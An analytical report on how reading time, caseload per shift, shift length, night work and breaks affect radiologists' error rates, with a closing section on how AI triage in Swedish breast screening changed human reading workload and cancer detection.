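Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, avoided part of this problem. They analysed 5,191 CT scans of the colon, which seven radiologists at two English hospitals had searched for cancers and for polyps that might become cancers. They measured each radiologist's usual search time using only the scans on which that person had reported no polyp, because those reading times included no time spent measuring or describing one.

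Radiologists who took longer than their colleagues at the same hospital found more polyps. A 16% increase in reading time was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the share of scans with a confirmed polyp, which averaged 10.3%. The slower readers' positive reports were no less likely to be correct.

This is better evidence than the time spent on the missed case, but it compares different radiologists, and only seven of them. The slower ones may have been more careful in other ways. Such comparisons can easily mislead. The average normal scan took 17.4 minutes at one hospital and 34.6 at the other, yet the faster hospital confirmed polyps in 12.2% of its scans and the slower one in 9.5%. Differences in patients, software or the search for disease outside the colon could all have contributed.

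The reading times were approximate. Obaro and colleagues used the gap between one signed report and the next, and discarded gaps shorter than five minutes or longer than an hour. Logs from image-viewing software can be more detailed, but they also only approximate active reading time, as researchers who studied chest CT reading with AI have warned (reported in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A scan may be open while the radiologist is on the phone.

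### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have the same radiologists read two matched sets of scans whose findings are already known. Half of the radiologists, chosen at random, would read set A at normal speed and set B faster, and the other half would do the reverse. This would keep differences in the difficulty of the sets or the skill of the readers from distorting the comparison.

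Sokolovskaya and colleagues came fairly close to this design, and they called for a larger study at several hospitals. Such a study would be most useful if it included a cut of the size that departments actually make. Suppose readers miss 10% of abnormal scans at normal speed, and a 17% cut in time raises that to 15%, as the m^f rule predicts. Researchers would need about 700 abnormal scans at each speed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Twenty radiologists could manage this if each read 35 abnormal scans at each speed. With as many normal scans mixed in, and ten minutes per scan at normal speed, each would have to read for about 21 hours. (The number is rough, because readings by the same person, or of the same scan, are not independent.)

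Researchers should give readers a time limit for the whole session and let them divide it among the scans, as they would at work. The sessions should last for hours, given what Edwards's radiologists said about keeping up the pace. The researchers should count false alarms as well as misses. They should also include a speed slower than normal, since harm from hurrying people does not prove that slowing them down would help.

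### Whether slowing readers down helps

Some evidence suggests that slowing down might not improve detection. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one of the seven raised detection. That method used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

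The task was not medical, and a forced delay does not guarantee more searching, because a person who has already decided that an image is empty can wait until the computer accepts an answer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. In that experiment, test trials with feedback reduced misses of rare targets, and the searchers also chose to spend longer looking at empty displays, though only 8% longer (2.99 seconds on average, compared with 2.76). A rule that only delayed the sign-off of each scan would be more like Wolfe's forced delay than this voluntary searching.

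Some readers seem to stop too soon. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) used a task that imitates the reading of medical images and found that people who missed a second target tended to have ended their search early. Because participants chose when to stop, this does not prove that they would have found the target by searching longer, but it makes that plausible.

Searching for longer can also produce more false alarms. Christensen and colleagues found that observations trainee radiologists made towards the end of a search were more likely to be false alarms than real findings. This is a good reason not to extend every search indefinitely, although late observations can still be useful. If two out of three late observations are false, a reader who stops early misses one abnormality for every two false alarms avoided. Most people would accept two false alarms to find a treatable cancer, but few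 would accept them to find a harmless cyst.

AI may also change how radiologists spend their reading time. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists reading mammograms with AI looked only briefly at places the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, and were still good at rejecting them. According to the article, however, readers may put less effort into their own search when the AI marks nothing. Both habits shorten reading time, but only the second is likely to cause missed cancers, and researchers cannot distinguish the two from total minutes per case.

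## Setting a limit on cases per shift

A manager can cap the number of cases per shift instead of setting a time for each case. To choose the cap, they need to know how the risk of an error in each case changes as a shift gets busier. The largest relevant study is *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018). It analysed 2.9 million examinations from the 2015 records of one teleradiology practice, where radiologists read scans sent from hospitals elsewhere.

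The practice's radiologists wrote preliminary reports. Other radiologists reviewing the scans, or the practice's internal quality checks, found errors, and a committee decided which discrepancies were major. It confirmed 4,294 major discrepancies, or about 1.5 per thousand examinations.

Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. The radiologists also worked faster on shifts with errors, reading about 13 examinations an hour (4.6 minutes each) compared with 11 (5.5 minutes each) on shifts without. Both hourly figures had standard deviations of more than 6, so many error-free shifts were faster than the average shift with an error.

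### Why busy shifts contain more errors anyway

A shift with more cases gives the reader more chances to make an error, even if the risk per case stays the same. Suppose a department runs 100 quiet shifts of 20 cases and 100 busy shifts of 80, and its readers make two errors per thousand cases on both. They will make 4 errors on the quiet shifts and 16 on the busy ones. The average shift has 50 cases, but the average shift with an error has 68 (if no shift has two errors). That difference alone therefore doesn't show that each case is riskier on a busy shift.

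This is exposure bias, and its size is easy to estimate. If the risk per case is small and constant, the average number of cases on shifts with errors is roughly

average cases per shift + (standard deviation)² ÷ average cases per shift

In the example the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives 50 + 900/50 = 68. Hanna and colleagues reported an average of 67.6 cases per shift and a standard deviation of 60.24, for which the formula gives 121. The actual figure was 119. Their most striking comparison is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if volume had no effect on the risk per case. Volume could still have had an effect, because busy shifts may have contained more easy cases, which could have hidden it.

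The hourly comparison has the same problem, because a faster shift contains more cases than a slower one of the same length. If all the shifts had been equally long and every case had carried the same risk of error, shifts with errors would have averaged about 15 examinations an hour, more than the 13 observed. Comparing long shifts with short ones does not avoid the bias either.

The timing of errors within a shift is more informative. Errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average, and most often between 10 and 12 hours. The number of shifts cannot explain that peak, because every shift that lasted that long also included the earlier hours. But a count of errors cannot rule out that the radiologists read more cases per hour late in their shifts. Ridley's *Timing of interpretation not an issue for reading accuracy* describes an earlier, much smaller test. In 2009, the teleradiology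 company Virtual Radiologic compared early and late readings by 19 overnight radiologists and found no loss of accuracy. In any case, a late peak is evidence about long hours, which a cap on cases would address only indirectly.

### Errors per case in one neuroradiology department

Researchers can avoid exposure bias by dividing the errors made at each shift volume by the number of cases read at that volume. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues did this in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024) for CT and MRI scans read by 16 neuroradiologists at a large US academic hospital. The department recorded 643 errors between 2014 and 2020, or 2.36 per thousand examinations, and judged 92% of them clinically significant.

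The researchers then searched for the cut-offs that best separated low-risk from high-risk shifts. They tried one, two and three cut-offs, and left out shifts with ten or fewer examinations.

| Search | Examinations in the shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 11–26 | 1.59 |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 |
| Two cut-offs | 11–19 | 1.34 |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 |
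| Three cut-offs | 11–24 | 1.59 |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 |

Ivanovic and colleagues concluded that departments should limit neuroradiologists to between 19 and 26 examinations per shift. In a survey they cite, the heads of 42 academic neuroradiology divisions put the ideal number at 25–33.

Two percentages in the paper exaggerate the benefit of a limit. The error rate at 67–90 examinations is 126% higher than the rate at 19 or fewer, not 226% higher as the researchers write, because 3.03 is 226% *of* 1.34. Limiting shifts to 19 examinations could reduce errors by 43%, not the 57% they suggest, because 1.34 is 57% *of* 2.36.

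The exact cut-offs are not very reliable. This kind of search finds a "best" cut-off even when risk rises smoothly, and it tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups on either side. The first boundary was at 26, 19 and 24 in the three searches, so there is no sign of a natural threshold.

The lowest rate is also imprecise. The published odds ratios (which nearly equal risk ratios for events this rare) and P values imply that only about 30 of the errors occurred on shifts of 19 or fewer examinations, so the true rate could be from about 0.9 to 1.9 per thousand. The difference between that group and the 20–28 group could be due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the large difference in error rates between shifts of up to 26 examinations (roughly 95 errors) and busier shifts (roughly 550), even after a search through every possible cut-off.

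The drop to 2.07 at 91 or more examinations is based on only about 25 errors and is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.03. Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the drop to the small sample, which seems reasonable. The busiest shifts may also have contained more simple scans.

The analysis also did not account for shift length, which ranged from six hours on weekday evenings to up to 12 at weekends. If readers spend two thirds of a shift reading, they have about nine minutes for each of 26 examinations in a six-hour shift and about 18 minutes in a 12-hour shift. Some of the quiet shifts may have been short, and their low error rates may partly reflect shorter hours.

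The researchers also didn't control for the complexity of the scans. They suspect that busy shifts included more simple scans, such as normal head CTs. If so, the table understates how much a higher volume raises the risk for any given scan.

The department also found only a fraction of its errors. It reviewed every amended report, and on each clinical shift a neuroradiologist re-read three scans that a computer had picked at random. The random checks should catch errors from busy and quiet shifts equally well. Reviewing amended reports might not, because patients scanned on busy shifts may have been more likely to have another scan soon afterwards, giving colleagues more chances to notice an earlier miss.

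The team's 2023 comparison of examinations with and without errors also linked errors to busier shifts, with an odds ratio of 1.27 according to Imaging Technology News (2023). It used the same department's records, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Comparing radiologists with their own normal day

Sixty scans may be a normal day for one radiologist and far too many for another, so Ömer Kasalak's team at the University of Groningen compared each radiologist's workload, measured in relative value units, with that person's own daily average. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Workload and Radiology Diagnostic Errors* (2023), the team searched three years of CT reports from office hours for addenda describing a missed abnormality.

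Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports 49 errors, which occurred on days when the radiologists' workload averaged 121% of normal (P = .008). However, 15 of the errors occurred on days with a below-average workload, and errors did not become more common towards the end of the day.

This method removes differences between fast and slow readers, but not exposure bias. If daily workloads had a standard deviation of 46% of the average, a constant risk per unit of work would produce the whole 21% excess. A standard deviation of 30% would produce an excess of 9%. Workloads could easily vary that much in a teaching hospital, where meetings, teaching and procedures take up much of some days. The low P value is evidence that errors fell on busier days, but they would do so even if extra work did not make readings less accurate.

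### Trainees on call

Much of the remaining evidence comes from trainees (residents in the United States) who write provisional reports at night or at weekends. Senior radiologists later check every report, so researchers can calculate discrepancies per case without relying on the few errors found by chance.

Wildman-Tobriner, Cline and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Resident On-Call Performance*, studied 518 weekend shifts. Of 4,695 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, some of which also covered the chest, 145 had discrepancies that could affect the patient's short-term care. The odds of such a discrepancy were about three times as high on shifts with at least 51 CT scans as on shifts with 30 or fewer, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 6.5. The odds were also 1.6 times as high when six or more CT scans were read within 30 minutes either side of the scan as when five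 or fewer were (interval 1.1 to 2.3).

Both comparisons are per scan, so exposure bias doesn't affect them. The second is especially relevant to time budgets because it measures how busy the resident was at the time. But patients may also be sicker during a busy hour, for instance after a road accident, and their scans would be harder to read at any speed.

*Effect of Work Hours, Caseload, Shift Type, and Experience* (Davenport, Ellis and colleagues, 2010) also reported an odds ratio of 1.6, this time for increasing cases per hour. This result is weaker than it looks, because the paper's odds ratios seem to describe shifts and not scans, which would reintroduce exposure bias. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for traditional overnight shifts compared with shorter "nightfloat" shifts was 1.2. Residents had slightly fewer discrepancies per scan on the traditional shifts (0.79% compared with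 0.85%), but a larger share of those shifts had at least one discrepancy (27% compared with 22%). The confidence interval for the 1.6, from 1.5 to 1.7, is also much narrower than the 119 discrepancies in the data can support.

Several researchers found no significant effect of volume. The most informative of these studies is *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, which covers 8,062 reports from 12-hour overnight shifts, 79 of them with major discrepancies. After adjustment for the type of scan and other factors, the odds of a discrepancy did not rise with the number of examinations in the shift. A typical shift had about 50 examinations, and given the margin of error, 25 more could still raise the odds by up to about a quarter.

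*Increasing Neuroradiology Exam Volumes On-Call Do Not Result in Increased Major Discrepancies*, by Verdoorn, Hunt and colleagues, examined overnight neuroradiology CT scans at the Mayo Clinic. Between 2006 and 2010, the number of scans rose from 3.0 to 5.2 per weeknight and from 5.4 to 7.6 per weekend night, while the major discrepancy rate fell from 2.7% to 2.3%. But five such scans are not many for a nine-hour night, and the count leaves out the body scans, X-rays and ultrasound that the residents also read. The figures imply about 40 major discrepancies in the first year and 50 in the last, too few to rule out a rise of almost 30% in the rate.

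Shah, Hoch and colleagues (2010), in *Correlation Among On-Call Resident Study Volume, Discrepancy Rate, and Turnaround Time*, had even less data, with about 21 major discrepancies in 1,133 scans. They found no significant correlation between shift volume and discrepancy rate, but the coefficient was 0.35, so busier shifts did tend to have higher rates in their sample.

Newer studies don't settle the matter. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study in Shanghai, examined 8,338 emergency reports written by junior radiologists and checked by senior colleagues.

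| Period | Reports per hour | Reports corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift, 8 am–11 am | 30.3 | 28.9% |
| Day shift, 11 am–4 pm | 23.6 | 22.2% |
| Night shift, 8 pm–2 am | 30.1 | 22.9% |
| Night shift, 2 am–8 am | 10.3 | 19.0% |

On both shifts, the correction rate fell when the work slowed down, even though the readers had been working longer. Pace can't fully explain the correction rates, because the first parts of the two shifts were equally busy but had quite different rates. The senior radiologists may also have corrected less as they tired.

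*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared 993 overnight reports from a Nottingham hospital with the consultants' final versions. The hour before midnight had the most discrepancies (20) but also the most scans (135), so its discrepancy rate of 14.8% was close to the overall rate of 14.5%. The rate was 15.7% across the six busiest hours of the night and 12.3% in the other hours, a difference that could be due to chance.

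### Cases per day and cases per year

Reading more cases over a year gives a radiologist more practice, which can improve accuracy, but reading more in a day leaves less time for each one.

*Is resident case volume a good indicator of clinical performance?* describes a University of Pittsburgh study of three graduating classes of residents. It compared how many examinations each resident had read during training with that resident's rate of major discrepancies. Performance was best at about 16,000 examinations, and residents who had read far fewer or far more did worse. Three classes from one programme are too few to determine the best number precisely. The residents with the highest totals may also have hurried most, in which case their worse performance would be an effect of daily pace.

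A reader can complete 8,000 cases a year by reading 40 a day for 200 days or 80 a day for 100 days. Both give the same amount of practice, but the second allows half as much time per case. A department that wants to keep its part-time readers in practice would therefore do better to give them more shifts rather than longer lists.

### What a cap could achieve

The studies that measured errors per case suggest that the risk rises as shifts get busier, though not all of them found a rise. In Ivanovic and colleagues' data, the error rate was 1.9 times as high in shifts of 67–90 examinations as in shifts of 11–24. The busier shifts had about four times as many examinations, so a rough estimate is just under 40% more errors per case for each doubling of volume.

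An effect of this size would mean about 20% more errors per case when a shift grows from 50 examinations to 75. The other results are compatible with that increase. It is just within the margin of error of the null result from 12-hour overnight shifts, and within the wide interval that Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues reported for busy weekend shifts.

On this estimate, 20% more cases per shift would mean about 9% more errors per case. Under the m^f rule, a 10% miss rate would rise to about 15%, an increase of nearly half. The true effect could lie anywhere in between. The first estimate may be too low because busy shifts probably contained easier scans, and the rule may overstate the increase, as it did for the IBM chip inspectors.

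A cap on cases per shift needs to specify the type of case and the length of the shift, or it will allow some readers far more time per case than others. Nineteen CT and MRI scans can fill a shift, but the plain X-rays in Lazic's study took only about a minute each.

A strict cap also requires many more readers. A department needs 128 shifts to read 10,000 scans at 78 per shift, but 526 at 19 per shift. If volume alone explained the difference between 3.03 and 1.34 errors per thousand scans, the 398 extra shifts would prevent 17 recorded errors, or about one for every 23 extra shifts.

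The benefit looks larger once unrecorded errors are included. Ivanovic and colleagues cite published major error rates of 2–6%, roughly 8 to 25 times the rate their own department recorded. If the unrecorded errors follow the same pattern as the recorded ones, the cap would prevent one error for every one to three extra shifts. A department that can't staff those shifts would have to leave scans waiting, and the delay could harm patients too.

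## Setting shift lengths and breaks

Even with a cap on cases, the right shift length and break times depend on why readers tire. "Fatigue" covers at least three problems that develop at different speeds. Eye strain builds up over hours of looking at a near screen. The vigilance decrement, a fall in detection during a long, monotonous watch, often appears within half an hour. A ten-minute break might restore attention. Lost sleep and night work impair judgment as well as attention, and a short break can't make up for a lost night's sleep.

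### After a day of reading

To see a near screen sharply, the eyes must turn inwards and their lenses change shape. Tired eyes do both less accurately. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested whether fatigue also makes detection less accurate. Forty readers, half of them residents, examined 60 sets of bone X-rays before and after a day's work. Half of the sets showed a fracture.

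The readers' accuracy score fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen fracture case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so readers put 14.8% of such pairs in the wrong order, up from 11.5%. Their eyes also focused less accurately. HealthLeaders reported that the working day averaged about eight hours. Diagnostic Imaging quoted Krupinski as saying that the sample was only just large enough to detect the difference.

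Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues ran a similar test with 44 readers and 100 short CT sequences, half of which contained a lung nodule (*Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, 2012). Accuracy was again lower after work (P = .0246), but according to *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019), only the residents got worse, from 79% to 75%. The same review describes a third experiment, in which 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures on CT as well as 20 rested ones did (0.945 and 0.944).

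Accuracy therefore seems to fall slightly over a normal working day, mainly among trainees. It is unknown how much of the loss comes from the eyes, because readers are also mentally tired by the end of the day and none of the three experiments tested whether those with the worst eye strain lost the most accuracy. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes eye-tracking of some of the fracture readings, which showed that readers took longer to first look at a fracture late in the day. Blurred vision could cause this delay by shrinking the area they take in at each glance, but a less efficient search could also cause it.

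### Working through the night

The cleanest evidence on lost sleep comes from Hanna's team, which tested 12 radiologists on bone X-rays during a normal day and again on the morning after a night shift. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.806, a much larger drop than Krupinski and colleagues found after a day's work. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (2020) adds that the tired radiologists took 34% longer to first look at a fracture.

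In the search-time model, taking 34% longer to find each target has the same effect as cutting search time by 25%, which would raise a 10% miss rate to 18%. But these radiologists spent longer than usual on each X-ray and made 60% more glances. That should have more than made up for the slower search, but they were still less accurate. A longer time budget may therefore not fully compensate for lost sleep. The experiment was small, with 20 X-rays per session, and it tested people after a night shift rather than during one.

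Records from real night shifts show a smaller effect. In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020), Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues analysed 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Thirty-two fellows (radiologists in advanced training) read the scans outside office hours, and senior radiologists then reviewed all of them.

| Shift | Scans | Clinically important errors |
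|---|---|---|
| Day (7 am–6 pm) | 2,195 | 2.0% |
| Night, first half | 4,537 | 2.5% |
| Night, second half | 3,358 | 3.7% |

Haste is an unlikely explanation because the fellows had less work per hour at night. They also had at least 11 hours off before each shift, and their schedules gave them more rest than the US rules for residents require.

Twenty-two of the 32 fellows had a higher error rate at night. Chance could easily produce this split even if none of the fellows was especially suited to night work. The average fellow read only about 69 scans by day, and at an error rate of 2.0% would make one or two errors. If night work had raised every fellow's true error rate from 2.0% to 3.0%, about nine of the 32 would still have shown no increase. A department can't use records this short to identify the people who read well at night.

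The data also can't show whether the second half of the night was worse because the fellows had been working longer or because of the time of night. The same problem affects an earlier study of 12-hour overnight shifts, which found no effect of case numbers. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, its rate of major discrepancies was about 2% in the last two hours and 1% before that. The late peak in Hanna and colleagues' teleradiology records also fits either explanation.

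If long hours are the problem, a hospital could split the night between two readers. With their first-half error rate, the fellows in Patel and Pizzitola's study would have made 85 errors in the second half instead of 125, or about ten fewer a year. If the problem is the time of night, a second reader might do no better at 4 am, and the hospital would gain more by sending its scans to radiologists in a place where it is daytime. Patient Safety Solutions describes a small US hospital that did this with radiologists in Israel.

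Not all evidence shows a rise in errors at night. In the Shanghai study by Wu and colleagues, senior radiologists corrected 25.1% of reports from day shifts and 21.9% of those from night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten of the 14 junior radiologists had lower correction rates at night. The junior radiologists wrote 20.2 reports an hour at night and 26.1 by day, and the hospital gave them at least 24 hours' rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The lighter workload and the rest may have kept errors from rising at night.

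But tired checkers may again explain this, since the senior radiologists were also working at night. Patel and Pizzitola's study is the better guide to how many errors readers make at night, because its senior radiologists checked the scans the following day. *Correction*, Huhtanen's amendment to a study of fracture X-rays, also reports no significant overall rise in errors on evening or night shifts, although residents made more errors at night.

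Working several nights in a row may add to the risk. Patient Safety Solutions cites research on shift workers outside healthcare in which the risk of an incident was 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth. On successive day shifts, the increases were 2%, 7% and 17%. Radiologists may not follow the same pattern, but a department that records errors by date could check.

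### Attention over half an hour

Research on the vigilance decrement began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. Detection fell after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such monitoring to 30 minutes at a time.

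Psychologists disagree about why performance can decline with time on task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes three theories. Sustained attention may use up a limited mental resource, monotony may let the mind wander, or people may save effort by working faster and becoming less willing to report a target.

Mackworth's observers could miss a signal through a moment's inattention because the clock hand's jump was over in an instant. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a lapse may only delay the reader. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in English breast screening that covered 1,194,147 women. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order, so if attention falls during a batch, both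 will be least attentive for the same women. For a random half of the batches, a computer reversed the order for one reader. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order.

That comparison could not have detected even a large vigilance decrement. Suppose each reader's miss rate rises steadily from 10% at the start of a batch to 30% at the end, and the two readers miss cancers independently. Both readers would miss the same cancer 4.3% of the time if they worked in the same order and 3.7% of the time if they worked in opposite orders. Reversing the order for one reader would therefore lead to less than one extra cancer being found per 10,000 women, while the trial's margin of error extended to four per 10,000.

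Following individual readers through a batch is more informative. Their odds of detecting a cancer were 1% lower at the 40th case than at the first, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 7%. The share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. However, these results cover only the 20 to 30 minutes it takes to read 40 cases.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same trial's data to study sessions of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the course of 200 cases, the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55 and the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Cancer detection did not change significantly. The team had suggested batches of up to 60 cases after the original trial, according to the English research group CLAHRC WM,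 but in the 2024 paper they recommended letting experts read several sessions of up to 200 cases in a row if they wish.

However, the data are consistent with some loss of detection. The published odds ratio is 0.998 for every five extra cases, which compounds to about 8% fewer cancers detected over 200 cases, with a margin of error from 21% fewer to 3% more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. Their own estimate over the same span is a 4% fall, so the two results are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest.

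Over those 100 cases, the Norwegian readers' false alarms fell by 10 per thousand women and their detected cancers by 0.2 per thousand, or 50 fewer false alarms for every one fewer cancer detected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an unnecessary recall does. Neither study shows what would happen if readers had to read for two hours without stopping, because they chose when to take breaks, and those who felt tired may have stopped sooner.

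### When the reader cannot set the pace

Some experiments with test cases show much larger losses. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014), the re-analysis that showed readers speeding up during a session, also reports how their accuracy changed. The table shows the changes from the start of a session to the end. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance, and "points" are percentage points.

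| Cases in the session | Detection rate | Normal cases correctly identified | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points | −16% |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points* | +7 points* | −23% |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 point* | +27 points | −18% |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points* | not recorded |
| 100 CT sequences | −41 points | +3 points* | −9% |

The largest fall, 41 points in detection within a session, comes from the CT experiment that Krupinski and colleagues ran before and after work. A whole day's work lowered the residents' accuracy by only four points. The CT images scrolled at a preset speed for a preset time, so readers could not go back after a lapse of attention. This makes the task more like watching Mackworth's clock than ordinary reading.

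The re-analysis can't prove that the fixed pace was responsible. The mammogram sessions were also shorter, and the CT experiment used only a few different case orders, so the later nodules may have been harder to see. Between 41% and 76% of the cases in these studies were abnormal, far more than in screening. As readers learn how common abnormalities are in a test, they may change their standards in ways they would not at work.

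### The 20-minute limit at airports

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), people who screen cabin baggage at European airports should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, although they may do other work. The same limit applies to hold baggage and cargo, but only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) amended other parts of the regulation but left this limit in place.

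An airport security expert whom Buser and colleagues consulted said the limit probably comes from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening. For industrial inspection, by contrast, See and colleagues recommend a limit of two hours of continuous visual inspection, also to prevent vigilance effects. They take the figure from earlier work by Bainbridge and give no data for it. Many inspectors would rarely reach either limit, because other parts of the job interrupt their viewing every 5 to 15 minutes.

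Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the European rule in a simulation (*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 2020). One group of professional screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and another screened for 60 minutes without a break. Detection performance did not decline in either group, though the screeners who took breaks reported less distress.

The team then spent four months at an international airport. The aviation authorities let 22 screeners continue for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to the usual 20. The X-ray system inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into some images of real bags, so the researchers could measure detection during ordinary work.

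The 22 screeners' detection stayed steady over a session when the workload was low or average. When many images arrived per minute, they sped up as the session went on and detected fewer threats. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. The study gives less support to a full hour, because the screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average.

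An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled. At slower rates, detection held steady. That threshold may not apply elsewhere, since the 22 screeners in the newer study averaged about seven images a minute and coped with an average workload. A manager could instead measure detection at different workloads and shorten viewing periods only when the work is busiest.

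### What breaks achieve and what they cost

Experiments have not shown a clear benefit from scheduled breaks. Besides the simulation with professional screeners, Buser and colleagues describe an experiment by Chavaillaz's team in which beginners screened bags for an hour. Some took five- or ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, and others took breaks when they liked. The groups' performance did not differ. These studies tested breaks within about an hour of work, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a meal break in a 12-hour shift.

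Radiology has even less evidence. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found in 2019 that nobody had robustly tested break schedules, caffeine or better lighting in real reading rooms. In the later breast-screening analysis, readers recalled more women just after a break than just before it, but did not clearly detect more cancers. The recall rate was highest at the start of the working day, at about 5% of women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore advise departments to minimise interruptions and let readers choose their own breaks.

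Breaks also reduce reading time. Suppose a reader has 320 net reading minutes for 60 X-rays, and the department adds two 15-minute breaks without removing any cases. The time budget falls from 5.3 minutes per X-ray to 4.8, and under the m^f rule, a 20% miss rate would rise to 23%. To be worthwhile, the breaks would have to prevent at least as many misses as the faster reading adds. To keep the old time budget, the department would have to cut the list to 54 X-rays.

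Spreading readers' other tasks through the day would also break up long stretches of viewing without reducing reading time, provided that those tasks do not interrupt a case. Readers who spend a third of an eight-hour shift on calls, meetings and teaching already have as much time away from images as the European baggage rule requires, although it may come all at once.

In departments where readers set their own pace, the evidence for changing night shifts is stronger than the evidence for imposing a break every 20 minutes. The fellows in Patel and Pizzitola's study made nearly 50% more errors per scan in the second half of the night than in the first. A department could start by moving scans that can safely wait from those hours to the next day, as long as it gives the day readers time to read them.

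## What AI triage leaves for human readers

Moving scans from night to day doesn't reduce the number a department has to read. AI triage can, but it mostly removes the quick cases, so reading time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of cases. How much time readers still need depends on which of four arrangements the department chooses.

| Arrangement | What people still read | Effect on reading time |
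|---|---|---|
| Reordering the worklist | Every case, in a different order | Almost none |
| Replacing one of two readers | Every case once, and some twice | Fewer readings, though each may take longer |
| Removing cleared cases | Flagged cases only | Fewer cases, but more minutes for each |
| Drafting the report | Every case, and the draft | Less dictation, plus the time to check the draft |

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

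Breast screening in Sweden, as in England, normally uses two readers for each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were meant to switch on the AI's marks for suspicious areas only at the end of their own reading.

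The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those results, which are in the last two rows of the table.

| | With AI | Double reading |
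|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about the same number of false alarms. This is the clearest evidence that AI support can reduce human work and improve accuracy.

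The benefit to patients is less certain. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything up to 20% more as no worse. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the margin of error. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but the higher detection rate may also include some cancers that would never have caused harm.

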